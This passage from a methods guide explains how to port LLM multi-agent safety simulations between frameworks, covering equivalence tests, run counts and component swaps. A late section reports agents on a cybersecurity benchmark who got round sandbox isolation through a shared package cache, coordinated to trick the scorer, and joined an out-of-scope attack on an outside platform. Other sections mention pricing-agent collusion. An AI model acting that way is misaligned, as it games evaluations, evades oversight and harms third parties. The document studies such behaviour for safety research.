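Complete runs are still necessary, because a small difference in one month can grow over a year. Before they look at the results, the researchers should choose which outcomes to compare and the largest difference they will accept.

#### The direction of effects

Some studies claim only that a change in conditions makes misbehavior more or less common. To test such a claim, researchers run both conditions in both frameworks and check whether the effect has the same direction in each. The claim can pass this test even if the port's overall collapse rate differs from the original's.

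Rebuilding a simulation in a second framework is a useful test of an effect only under conditions where the effect could appear. In GovSim, the fishers choose their first catch before they talk, so if a model's fishers empty the lake with that catch, they never reach the conversation. Removing the conversation would then change nothing in either framework, and the matching results would not show whether its effect depends on the framework.

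Sarangi and colleagues ran into a similar problem in a simulated social network. They expected agents to be more active when an algorithm selected the posts they saw. With a limit of 12 actions per turn, agents averaged 11.2 actions with a chronological feed and 11.4 with the algorithm expected to work best, which was not a significant difference. With a limit of 20, the averages were 15.6 and 16.9, and the difference was significant. Simulations in two frameworks with the same low limit would both have shown no significant effect.

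### Step 4 (partly a proposal): Swap one component at a time

If the original and the port still disagree, researchers can exchange parts until they find the one responsible. Sarangi and colleagues divide a simulation into environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation, or EASE for short:

| Part | What it does | In the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Keeps the state of the world, shows agents their part of it and resolves their actions | The stock, the monthly report and the rule for scarce fish |
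| Agents | Combine a model with instructions, a persona, memory and reasoning steps | John's prompt and memories |
| Simulation engine | Determines who acts, when and how often | Simultaneous catches, then a conversation |
| Evaluation | Questions the agents and calculates the results | The counts of over-fishing and broken quotas |

They used this division to vary their echo-chamber simulation within SiliSocS. In a version that resembled Twitter, they changed the agents' memory design, whether the program reminded agents of their own previous opinions, and the model. The table gives final polarization and, after the slash, each agent's correlation with its neighbors:

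| Agent design | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original memory, with reminder | 2.990 / 0.411 | 2.605 / −0.110 |
| Original memory, no reminder | 2.695 / 0.295 | 2.485 / −0.114 |
| Simpler memory, with reminder | 2.641 / 0.193 | 2.437 / 0.034 |
| Simpler memory, no reminder | 2.391 / 0.120 | 2.298 / 0.033 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the original memory design and the reminder, which a programmer might have regarded as bookkeeping, each strengthened the echo chamber. With Qwen3.5-4B, however, the original memory design was associated with a lower correlation between neighbors, although runs varied enough that this could be chance. A component that explains a mismatch with one model may not explain it with another.

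Nobody appears to have published this kind of exchange between two frameworks. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose the fishery collapses in 8 of 40 runs of the LangGraph original and in 26 of 40 runs of the Concordia port, although the port passed all the scripted tests.

The researchers check evaluation first because they can rescore saved logs without calling a model. They run both scoring programs on both sets of logs. The programs might disagree about a catch of 9.9 tons from a lake holding 98 tons of fish, which is over-fishing if the limit is a tenth of the current stock but not if it is a fixed 10 tons. In this case the programs agree, so the scoring did not cause the mismatch.

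That leaves three parts, each of which can come from the original or the port. There are eight combinations, including the two complete versions:

| Environment | Agents | Engine | Runs that collapse, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 8 |
| Port | Original | Original | 9 |
| Original | Original | Port | 7 |
| Port | Original | Port | 10 |
| Original | Port | Original | 24 |
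| Port | Port | Original | 27 |
| Original | Port | Port | 25 |
| Port | Port | Port | 26 |

Using the port's agents raises the collapse rate by an average of 42.5 percentage points. The port's environment raises it by 5 points, which could easily be chance, and its engine makes no difference on average, so the cause is almost certainly in the agents.

Testing all eight combinations takes 320 runs, or up to 19,200 catch decisions plus the conversations. Researchers with a smaller budget could start with the port and replace one part at a time, which needs only three new combinations, but they might miss effects that depend on more than one part. For example, an engine that calls the fishers in turn may matter only if the environment also shows each fisher what the others have left.

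The researchers next swap smaller parts of the agents. The model, instructions and persona are the same in both versions, so they test memory and reasoning. Giving the port the original's memory code only reduces the number of collapses from 26 to 25. The prompt differences found in the scripted tests include one more possible cause. The port's agents use a Concordia component that prompts the model to describe what kind of person John is before he chooses a catch. The programmer had kept this default component, thinking it was harmless.

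Without that question, the port collapses in 9 of 40 runs. When the researchers add the question to the original, collapses rise from 8 to 25. The second test matters because removing a component can also change other things, such as prompt length. Since the effect appears in both frameworks, the self-description is a convincing cause, and the researchers should state in the specification whether it belongs in the simulation.

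Real frameworks may be harder to separate into parts. Concordia's game master describes the world and resolves actions, and in some versions it also chooses who acts next, a job EASE assigns to the engine. Researchers who can't separate two functions should swap them together and attribute the difference to the pair. If they can't connect one framework's agents to the other's environment, they can still save the prompts from both versions, send them to the model through the same code and compare the catches. That would show whether the prompts cause the difference in individual decisions, but not whether they are enough to make the lake's fish population collapse.

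## Deciding statistically whether two frameworks agree

Suppose the fishery collapses in 6 of 20 runs in the original framework and in 10 of 20 runs in the port. The collapse rate is 20 percentage points higher in the port, with a 90% confidence interval from 5 points lower to 45 points higher. A standard significance test gives p ≈ 0.20, and many papers would report that the frameworks "did not differ significantly". But if the true rates were 30% and 50%, a test with 20 runs per framework would miss the difference about three times in four.

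Axtell and colleagues were uneasy about using a significance test in the first docking study, because researchers using one assume that the models agree until the data contradict it. In a footnote, they suggested reversing the test so that researchers would have to reject the claim that the models differ, and added that this would require a tolerance, such as "no more than X percent". Drug regulators already used such a test to check that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in nearly the same amount as the original.

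### Two one-sided tests

The procedure, known as two one-sided tests or TOST, starts from the assumption that the frameworks differ by at least the equivalence margin. One test tries to reject the claim that the port's rate is lower by the margin or more, and the other tries to reject the claim that it is higher by the margin or more. The frameworks count as equivalent only if both tests succeed at the 5% level. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. For collapse rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, the interval is approximately

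(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.645 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

Some invented results show how the two kinds of test can combine:

| Collapses, original | Collapses, port | Difference in points (90% interval) | Significant difference? | Equivalent within ±10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 | +20.0 (−5.0 to +45.0) | No | Not shown |
| 108 of 360 | 119 of 360 | +3.1 (−2.6 to +8.7) | No | Yes |
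| 600 of 2,000 | 680 of 2,000 | +4.0 (+1.6 to +6.4) | Yes | Yes |
| 108 of 360 | 180 of 360 | +20.0 (+14.1 to +25.9) | Yes | No |

With 2,000 runs, a difference can be real but too small to matter. In Gringras's study, the ReAct scaffold's effect was statistically significant but within the ±2-point margin.

Researchers have used TOST on rebuilt language-model simulations, though not in safety research. In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) rebuilt other groups' tasks in their own framework and compared three with the originals, using 30 samples per version. All three passed the test. On one type of number puzzle, accuracy was 81.6% in the original and 84.4% in the rebuilt version. The interval for the difference, 1.5 to 4.2 points, excluded zero but fell within the 5-point margin.

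### Choosing the margin

Some of the margins in *Shachi* were wide. In an auction game, the margin for the agent's skill rating was 2.0, while the original's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7. For a score on keeping secrets, the margin was more than four times the standard deviation. Kuroki and colleagues based the margins on each measure's characteristics, but a test with such a wide margin can pass even if the software has noticeably shifted the results.

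Knopov and Shvai argue that researchers should set the margin before collecting data and base it on practical consequences, not on what the experiment can detect. In their own example, they compared two ways of training an image model and chose a margin of 0.01 on a quality score from 0 to 1, because a smaller gain would not justify the more complicated method. They admit that they chose this margin only when they analyzed the data.

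For a safety simulation, the margin should depend on the size of the claimed effect and on the base rate. Suppose a study reports that removing the monthly conversation raises the collapse rate from 30% to 70%. A 10-point difference between frameworks would not change that conclusion. But if the reported rise is only from 30% to 38%, a 10-point margin is too wide, because the frameworks could differ by more than the reported effect and still count as agreeing. The same margin is also too wide when misbehavior occurs in 2% of runs, since a sixfold increase would count as agreement.

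### How many runs

Knopov and Shvai also give a formula for the number of runs needed per framework, assuming that the two frameworks are truly identical:

n ≥ 2 × variance × (z₁ + z₂)² / margin².

A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so misbehavior in 30% of runs gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. At the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance that the test will confirm equivalence. It is 1.282 for 80% power and 1.645 for 90%. With a 10-point margin and 80% power,

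n ≥ 2 × 0.21 × 2.927² / 0.10² ≈ 360.

| Margin | Runs per framework, 80% power | Runs per framework, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 90 | 114 |
| ±10 points | 360 | 455 |
| ±5 points | 1,439 | 1,819 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. A comparison with 360 runs per framework requires up to 43,200 catch decisions, plus the conversations. A rate of 50% requires the most runs, so researchers who don't know the rate in advance can assume 50% and plan on 429 runs for 80% power or 542 for 90%.

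Even these numbers are optimistic, because they assume no true difference between the frameworks. If the original collapses in 30% of runs and the port in 35%, the difference is within the 10-point margin, but a test with 360 runs of each would confirm that only about 41% of the time.

Many published simulations use 20 or 30 runs per condition. In the naming game that Downes and colleagues rebuilt, 7 of 20 runs settled on one letter, which gave a 95% interval of 18% to 57% for the rate. If a second framework had also produced 7 of 20, the 90% interval for the difference would still have been ±25 percentage points. When both frameworks have a 30% rate, confirming equivalence within a 10-point margin takes at least 114 runs in each, because with fewer runs the interval can't fit inside the margin.

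Outcomes measured on a scale need fewer runs. If the margin is half the standard deviation, about 70 runs per framework give 80% power. If the margin equals the standard deviation, about 18 are enough, which explains how 30 samples could be enough in *Shachi*. For the fishery, researchers could compare the total catch in the first month as well as whether the lake collapsed. They would need a pilot to estimate the standard deviation, but a very small pilot can give a very imprecise estimate. Knopov and Shvai estimated from four runs in total that they needed 12 per method, with a 95% interval of 4 to 3,542. They recommend planning with an upper bound on the pilot's variance rather than its best estimate.

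### Rare misbehavior

The most serious kinds of misbehavior may never appear in a small experiment. If a behavior occurs in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 30 runs is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. With no cases in 30 runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is therefore still almost 10%. Two frameworks could both show no cases in 30 runs even if the behavior never occurs in one and occurs in 10% of runs in the other. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a case.

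Showing that two rare rates match is even harder. If both rates are 2% and the equivalence margin is 1 percentage point, each framework needs about 3,400 runs for 80% power.

Researchers can instead compare how often runs reach earlier, more common steps toward the behavior. Before John and Kate secretly empty the lake, for example, they might have to open a private channel, propose a joint catch above the quota, agree to it and ask for the fish. Even if only 1% of runs end with the lake emptied in secret, 40% may include a proposal, and a few hundred runs would be enough to compare the proposal rate between frameworks.

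Comparing single decisions takes even fewer model calls. Before their full runs, Downes and colleagues gave the model seven prepared memory states and sampled 300 answers for each state in every version of the game. This took 16,800 calls, about half as many as the full runs. But the samples predicted the outcomes of the full runs poorly. With an empty memory, the model chose the letter M 68% of the time in the baseline version, but only 35% of the baseline's 20 runs settled on M, though 20 runs are too few to rule out an even split. In the version that addressed the model as a player, it chose M less often (59%), yet every run settled on M.

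Interaction can also enlarge a difference between single agents. In the prisoner's dilemma run by Ye and colleagues, a change of persona format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation with fixed opponents by an average of 27 points, but shifted cooperation between two copies of the model by 75. For DeepSeek V3.2, interaction made the effect smaller. A mismatch in an early step is therefore good evidence that the frameworks differ, but a match in the early steps doesn't establish that rare outcomes match.

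Another way to reduce the number of language-model runs is to use scripted agents for the statistical comparison. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026), which simulates the market for AI benchmarks, bases its statistical claims on many rule-based runs and uses its few language-model runs mainly to examine the agents' reasoning. When a simulation is ported to another framework, scripted runs can establish that the software matches, but not that the language models misbehave equally often in both versions.

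### The run as the unit

Twenty runs of the fishery contain up to 1,200 catch decisions, and it is tempting to treat them as 1,200 observations. But the decisions within a run are not independent. When Kate over-fishes in March, everyone sees less fish in April and may respond. If the correlation between decisions in the same run is 0.3, the usual correction divides the sample size by

1 + (60 − 1) × 0.3 = 18.7,

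so the 1,200 decisions carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. The same applies to messages and to the five fishers. Researchers can still analyze individual decisions, provided that the model accounts for the run each one came from.

Ignoring variation among runs makes intervals far too narrow. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai, 95% intervals accounted for variation among test items but not among training runs. When runs varied most, these intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, and adding runs did not improve that rate. Likewise, simulating more months of the fishery in each run can't replace additional runs.

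Separate runs may not be independent, because they can share starting conditions. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how agents' opinions converge, includes 468 runs but only three random seeds. Runs with the same seed shared the same population and social network, so the study does not treat them as independent replications and warns that its intervals are probably too narrow. Similarly, a fishery study that uses one set of five personas supports claims only about those five, no matter how many times researchers run it. If both frameworks use the same list of starting conditions, researchers can pair runs that start the same way and compare them, as Ye and colleagues did with seeds. Pairing helps when the starting conditions influence the outcome.

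### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing averages would miss the difference between a lake that always collapses in month 6 and one that collapses equally often in month 2 or month 10. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which the first docking study used to measure the gap between distributions, would be 0.5 for these two lakes. Axtell and colleagues did not use it for their ten-run comparisons because it has little power in small samples.

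Its standard significance thresholds also assume measurements without ties, whereas many runs will collapse in the same month. A permutation test avoids this problem:

1. Calculate the gap between the original and the port.
2. Pool all the runs, shuffle the labels "original" and "port" among them, and calculate the gap again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one.

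The permutation test has to shuffle framework labels across whole runs, not single months or fishers. It also needs enough runs, because with three per framework there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and a two-sided p-value can't go below 0.10.

Both methods test for a difference, so a non-significant result is again not evidence of agreement. To show that the distributions match, researchers can choose several points in advance, such as the share of runs that have collapsed by months 3, 6 and 12, and apply TOST to each. If they require every point to pass, they need no correction for multiple tests, although passing all of them is less likely than passing any one.

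### Why identical settings give different runs

Repeated runs are needed even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, because a model on a provider's server can still give different answers to the same prompt. One reason is that computers round decimal numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

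Willison (2025) reports that in September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the variation comes mainly from changes in server load, not from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, which grows and shrinks with demand. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same batch would give the same result, but John's request shares its batch with strangers' requests. A seed fixes the random choice of words and has no effect on these calculations.

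The resulting changes in probability are tiny. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found them negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1, but they matter for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. A fisher whose model is almost evenly split between 10 and 12 tons may therefore choose differently in two runs with identical settings, and from then on the other fishers read a different history.

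Servers can avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that SGLang and vLLM, two programs for running downloadable models, support this, but that it is so slow that it is largely confined to debugging and verification. Fixing the order would help trace a mismatch between two frameworks, but many runs would still be needed, because one repeatable run is only one of the outcomes the simulation can produce. It also wouldn't help when a commercial provider updates a model without changing its name, a problem that *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. OpenAI includes a "system fingerprint" with each reply to help users notice such changes.

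### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the amount by which results vary when nothing has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured it for coding agents by running each of twelve configurations ten times on the same 500 tasks. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature zero, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different strategies.

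Setting the temperature to zero also lowered one model's solve rate, from 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature to 20.4%. In a safety simulation, a setting chosen for repeatability could similarly change the rate of misbehavior.

Researchers can measure the fishery's noise floor by comparing the original framework with itself. With a 30% collapse rate, two batches of 360 runs should differ by less than 7 percentage points in 95% of comparisons, and two batches of 20 runs by less than about 28. If the batches differ by much more, the runs are not independent or something has changed, such as the provider's model. Running the batches on different days makes such changes easier to detect. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists retries, timeouts and outside services as further sources of variation.

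Researchers who branch from a saved state should compare each changed branch with an unchanged branch restored in the same way, rather than with the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) restored exact copies of 24 saved agent states. Copies of the same state all continued identically, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states in one condition and 20 in another, because the live and restored runs read different portions of the random-number stream.

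The margin should be based on the largest difference that would leave a conclusion intact, which does not depend on the number of runs. The noise floor is unsuitable because it shrinks with more runs.

### Splitting the variation

With several models in each framework, researchers can estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. A simple model for the fishery is

log-odds of collapse = model + framework + pair,

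where "pair" is the extra effect of one particular model in one particular framework. Repeated runs of the same pair show how much is left to chance.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fitted a statistical model of this type to 166 public runs of a coding benchmark. The language model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 language models appeared in only one scaffold, so the models' effects were hard to separate from the scaffolds'. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. Even there, the 95% interval for the scaffold's share ran from 2% to 39%. Most pairings had only one run, so the pairing's share also included chance variation.

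A safety study can avoid both problems by running every model in every framework many times. With only two frameworks, it can't estimate how much frameworks vary in general, so the result applies only to those two. Testing whether a change of framework affects two models equally also takes twice as many runs per model-framework pair as comparing the frameworks on one model, because it compares two differences. For a 30% rate and a 10-point margin, that is 720 runs per pair instead of 360.

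A framework can explain a small share of the variation in safety scores and still have large effects on individual models. In Gringras's experiment, the scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%, but one scaffold made some models much safer and others much less safe on the same questions. Researchers therefore need to report results for each pair of model and scaffold as well as the shares of variation.

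### Reporting many configurations

Adding runs reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but not the effect of a choice that stays the same in every run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this distinction for settings such as the temperature and the scoring method. Researchers have to vary such settings or report how sensitive the result is to them.

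In a multiverse analysis, researchers calculate the result under every reasonable combination of choices. A specification curve plots the results from lowest to highest, each with its interval, above a grid that marks the choices behind each one. The grid shows whether all the high collapse rates come from the same memory rule.

Researchers can vary some choices without new runs because they affect only the analysis. Gringras analyzed the scaffold data in 18 ways, and map-reduce made answers significantly less safe in all of them. The critic's effect depended much more on the analysis. The main analysis found a small loss of safety, but in a broader set of 384 analyses, which left out one model, 74.2% found a significant improvement.

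Testing choices inside the simulation requires new runs, but the total number doesn't have to increase. For example, two turn orders, three memory rules and two persona formats make 12 configurations. With 30 runs of each, every framework has 360 runs, the same number as in the test of a single configuration. Researchers can apply TOST to the average difference between the frameworks and use the curve to look for configurations in which the frameworks diverge. Thirty runs per configuration can reveal large differences but are too few to confirm that the frameworks agree in any single configuration.

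## What agreement and disagreement between frameworks show

Suppose the fishery collapses in 30% of runs in LangGraph and 31% in Concordia, and the researchers did enough runs to establish equivalence. The schedulers, memory code and parsers that differ between the two versions are then unlikely to be causing the collapses. But a faithful port copies the prompts word for word and calls the same language model, so any effect these have on the result will appear in both frameworks.

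### Prompts that give away the answer

A line in John's persona such as "fishers are naturally competitive" could raise his catches in any framework, and the port would pass every docking test. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines how common such lines are in 576 simulation studies of human social behavior, drawn from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six principles. Agents should differ from one another (profile), influence one another (interaction) and remember what happened (memory). Prompts should not push them toward the expected result (minimal control), the agents should not know what the experiment is about (unawareness), and researchers should compare the outcome with data on real people (realism). Only 14 studies met all six.

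Six frontier models checked for minimal control and unawareness. They correctly identified the experiment from a study's instructions alone in 65.2% of cases, and flagged 50.6% of the prompts as constraining the outcome. For public-goods and common-pool games, the category that includes the fishery, they identified 91.2% of the experiments and flagged 43.0% of the prompts.

The figure for constraining prompts is less reliable than the recognition rate. Individual models flagged between 27% and 72% of prompts, and they often misclassified ordinary personality traits as steering. On a sample of 33 simulations, their agreement with human reviewers averaged 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The recognition rate also has a limitation, because a model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge while taking part.

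To see whether these flaws change results, the same researchers reproduced five published simulations and then removed the suspect features:

| Simulation | What the original prompt supplied | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | An instruction to show confirmation bias | The instruction was gone | Agents believing the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Social balance | Labels for every friendship and enmity | Agents inferred these from conversation | Balanced groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
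| Telephone game | An instruction to pass the message on accurately | The instruction was gone | The message lost its meaning faster |
| Herd effect | A count of other agents' answers | Agents discussed the question instead | Agents switched answers less often (the odds were 1.54 times higher in the original) |
| Network growth | Each agent's number of friends | Agents got to know one another by talking | A few agents still gathered very many friends |

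The results are milder than the paper's summary, which says that such phenomena "often vanish or reverse". Four effects weakened and one survived, and fake news still convinced about a third of the agents. The herd effect disappeared only in some configurations. In the telephone game, the message decayed about as fast without the instruction to be inaccurate as with it, but the p-value of 0.079 doesn't show that the two rates are equal.

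Social balance comes closest to a reversal. A group of three counts as balanced if all are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all are enemies. If every tie were mutual and decided by a coin toss, five of the eight combinations, or 62.5%, would be balanced. Compared with that baseline, the original 60.7% shows no preference for balance, and 34.4% shows a tendency away from it. This fits the revised version, in which agents often stayed friends with two agents who were enemies of each other.

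The researchers chose these five simulations because each broke one of the principles and had complete public code, so the four-out-of-five result is not an estimate for the whole field. They also exclude studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves, which make up much of safety research. A researcher testing whether agents will drain a shared reserve, for example, doesn't have to disguise it. But the fake-news result is a warning for any simulation with a leading prompt. In the fishery simulation, researchers can test the prompt's effect by deleting the suspect line from both versions. If collapses then fall from 30% to 5% in both frameworks, the original agreement came largely from that line.

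### Results the model may have read about

A neutral prompt does not rule out the possibility that a model's training data described the experiment and its usual outcome. Researchers have debated this possibility for the naming game, the matching game that Downes and colleagues rebuilt. In 2025, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported that populations of language models spontaneously settle on a shared name.

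Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first was that the code discards an agent's other names after a successful match, which makes another match on the same name more likely whatever the model does. The second was that the models' training data might have covered the experiment. Barrie and Törnberg gave fourteen models the instructions, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. A population would therefore produce the same record whether it worked out a convention itself or reproduced a result from the training data.

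The original team answered the objections in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They wrote that discarding names is a standard part of the naming game and only helps a pair to agree. They argued that different pairs will agree on different names, so the population would never reach a consensus if every agent stuck to its first success. When they asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, the models always answered one opponent. They also pointed to results that a memorized ending would not predict. Populations favored particular names even when single agents had no preference, and small committed minorities could overturn an established name. Some populations of Llama 3.1 70B switched conventions without any such minority.

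Barrie and Törnberg show that convergence alone is weak evidence of self-organization, since both explanations predict it. But they questioned the models outside the game and invited them to think of theories, so their results don't establish that the models used this knowledge while playing. The reply shows that the agents responded to their partners, because agents replaying a fixed ending would not have changed names under pressure from a minority. Training data could still be a cause. A model may have learned from it to repeat whatever worked recently, and agents with that habit could respond to their partners and still lead a whole population to agree.

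Later work supports the reply on which name wins. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how four models choose between two words and used the probabilities to simulate groups of 24. When the words were "her" and "his", groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences. An agent could not work out which word to converge on just from knowing that such games converge.

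Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested the role of prior knowledge. In one experiment, groups of 24 agents chose from ten names, which all the agents saw in the same order. The groups usually formed a convention with ten of the twelve models. When each agent got its own random order, seven of the eight models tested still formed a convention in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth did so in two runs out of three. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents mostly relied on a shared preference for certain names and had to negotiate more once the order no longer helped them. The parser could also account for some of the delay, because it replaced unreadable replies with a random name in the shuffled version but with the first name on the list in the earlier one.

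The same study found a clearer sign of remembered behavior in the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of 100 points. Normally neither player gets anything if the responder rejects the offer, yet people tend to reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the responder received 40 points for rejecting, then presented fixed offers of 10 to 50 points. A responder who wants the most points should reject everything below 40, but only one of the twelve models did. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which matches the human habit better than the new payoffs. Memory doesn't explain every failure, since Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

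A port would reproduce these patterns because they come from the model's training. In the fishery, researchers could change the regrowth rule so that the familiar answer is wrong. If the fish increase by 25% a month instead of doubling, the sustainable catch from a full lake falls from 50 tons to 20, or 4 tons for each fisher. Fishers who keep taking 10 tons each will empty the lake in the third month, in either framework. Researchers should ask them to calculate the sustainable catch in a separate prompt before concluding that they are greedy. An answer of 10 tons each would suggest a remembered number or poor arithmetic.

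### One model playing every agent

Most simulations use the same language model for all the agents, so the agents share its tendencies. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined how price collusion changes when sellers are less alike. Its agents, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, set prices in a simulated market over many periods. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but not the formula for demand. "Patient" agents were prompted to maximize profit over a long horizon, and "myopic" agents over a short one.

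| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |
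| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Q-learning is an older method in which a program learns from the rewards of its past actions. A port of the market with two patient agents could reproduce the 22% exactly, but neither version would show that the figure drops by more than half when the sellers have different horizons or data. But mixing model sizes barely affected the price, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Most of these comparisons vary the agents' goals or information, not the underlying model.

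Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, did vary the model. They ran 214 simulations of a social network with personas taken from real accounts on Moltbook, the network for AI agents. In each run, they divided the personas equally among two, three or four models, and across runs they rotated the assignments so that the same persona ran on different models. They then calculated how much of the variation in comments per post came from the model and how much from the persona:

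| Models in the network | Agents | Runs | Explained by model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Posts by gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments and posts by Magistral-Small the fewest. The same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small. The model's influence on comment counts could not have shown up in a network with a single model.

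The trend across the table is less certain than the existence of an effect. The networks grew along with the number of models, and the four-model runs left out one of the five models and used only two random seeds. The two-model figure also depends heavily on which models are included. Without the runs with GLM-4, the model's share fell from 10.2% to 2.3%.

A mixed group may not behave like the average of its members. In naming games that combined models from seven families, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that groups adopted the name the stronger model used. Researchers who add a second model to the fishery should therefore rotate the models among the agents (John, Kate, Luke and the others) and record which model proposed the quota. If the fish stock collapses with five copies of one model but survives with mixed groups, the collapse is a finding about groups of identical agents,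 which still matters to a company that plans to deploy thousands of copies.

### When only one framework shows the problem

A result that disappears when a simulation is ported to another framework is often a false alarm about the model in general, but misbehavior that depends on one orchestration is still a hazard in every system that uses it. In the travel-planning test by Emde and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 3.0 Flash succeeded far more often in LangGraph than in LlamaIndex. A developer who deploys the LangGraph version has to plan for the higher rate, even if the model looks safe in other frameworks.

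In July 2026, a software failure and agent misbehavior occurred together while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in separate sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the isolation failed.

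All the agents installed software through the same copy of Artifactory, a package repository that does not keep its users' activity separate. Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the benchmark. While looking for ways to cheat, some of them noticed traces of other agents' downloads. One agent then set up a message board by creating directories in the repository's cache, which required only permission to install packages.

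By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, published a summary under the report's title. The summary identifies an internal OpenAI model as the main model involved and attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

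These numbers are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the communication.

The shared repository was an implementation detail, not part of what ExploitGym tests. Because the agents shared it, the 1,200 agents can't be treated as independent runs. The attack was still real and hit a company outside the test. The failed isolation explains how the agents could coordinate, but not why they joined an attack they knew was out of bounds.

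### Claims about a model and claims about a system

A claim about a model, such as "this model tends to over-fish," should hold in more than one framework, with more than one reasonable wording, and in groups whose other members run on different models. To support a claim about a deployed system, such as "this harbor-management product over-fishes," the simulation has to match the product's own prompts, memory, tools and mix of agents, and results from other frameworks matter much less. Keppo and colleagues take this view of pricing agents and do not try to identify how the agents reason, because high prices harm customers whatever the reasoning behind them.

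The same results can therefore support one claim and not the other:

| Result | Claim about the model | Claim about a deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior is equally common in both frameworks | Supported for the prompts and groups tested | Supported if the product closely matches either version |
| A change in conditions has the same direction of effect in both, but the rates differ | Supported for the direction, not for a general rate | Each rate applies only to products like that version |
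| Misbehavior appears in only one framework | The model can misbehave in that setup | A hazard for anyone who deploys that setup |
| Misbehavior appears in neither framework | The rate is probably below the limit set by the number of runs | No evidence about products with other tools or memory |
| Misbehavior appears in both, until the prompt or the mix of models changes | Supported only for that prompt or mix | A hazard for products that share it |

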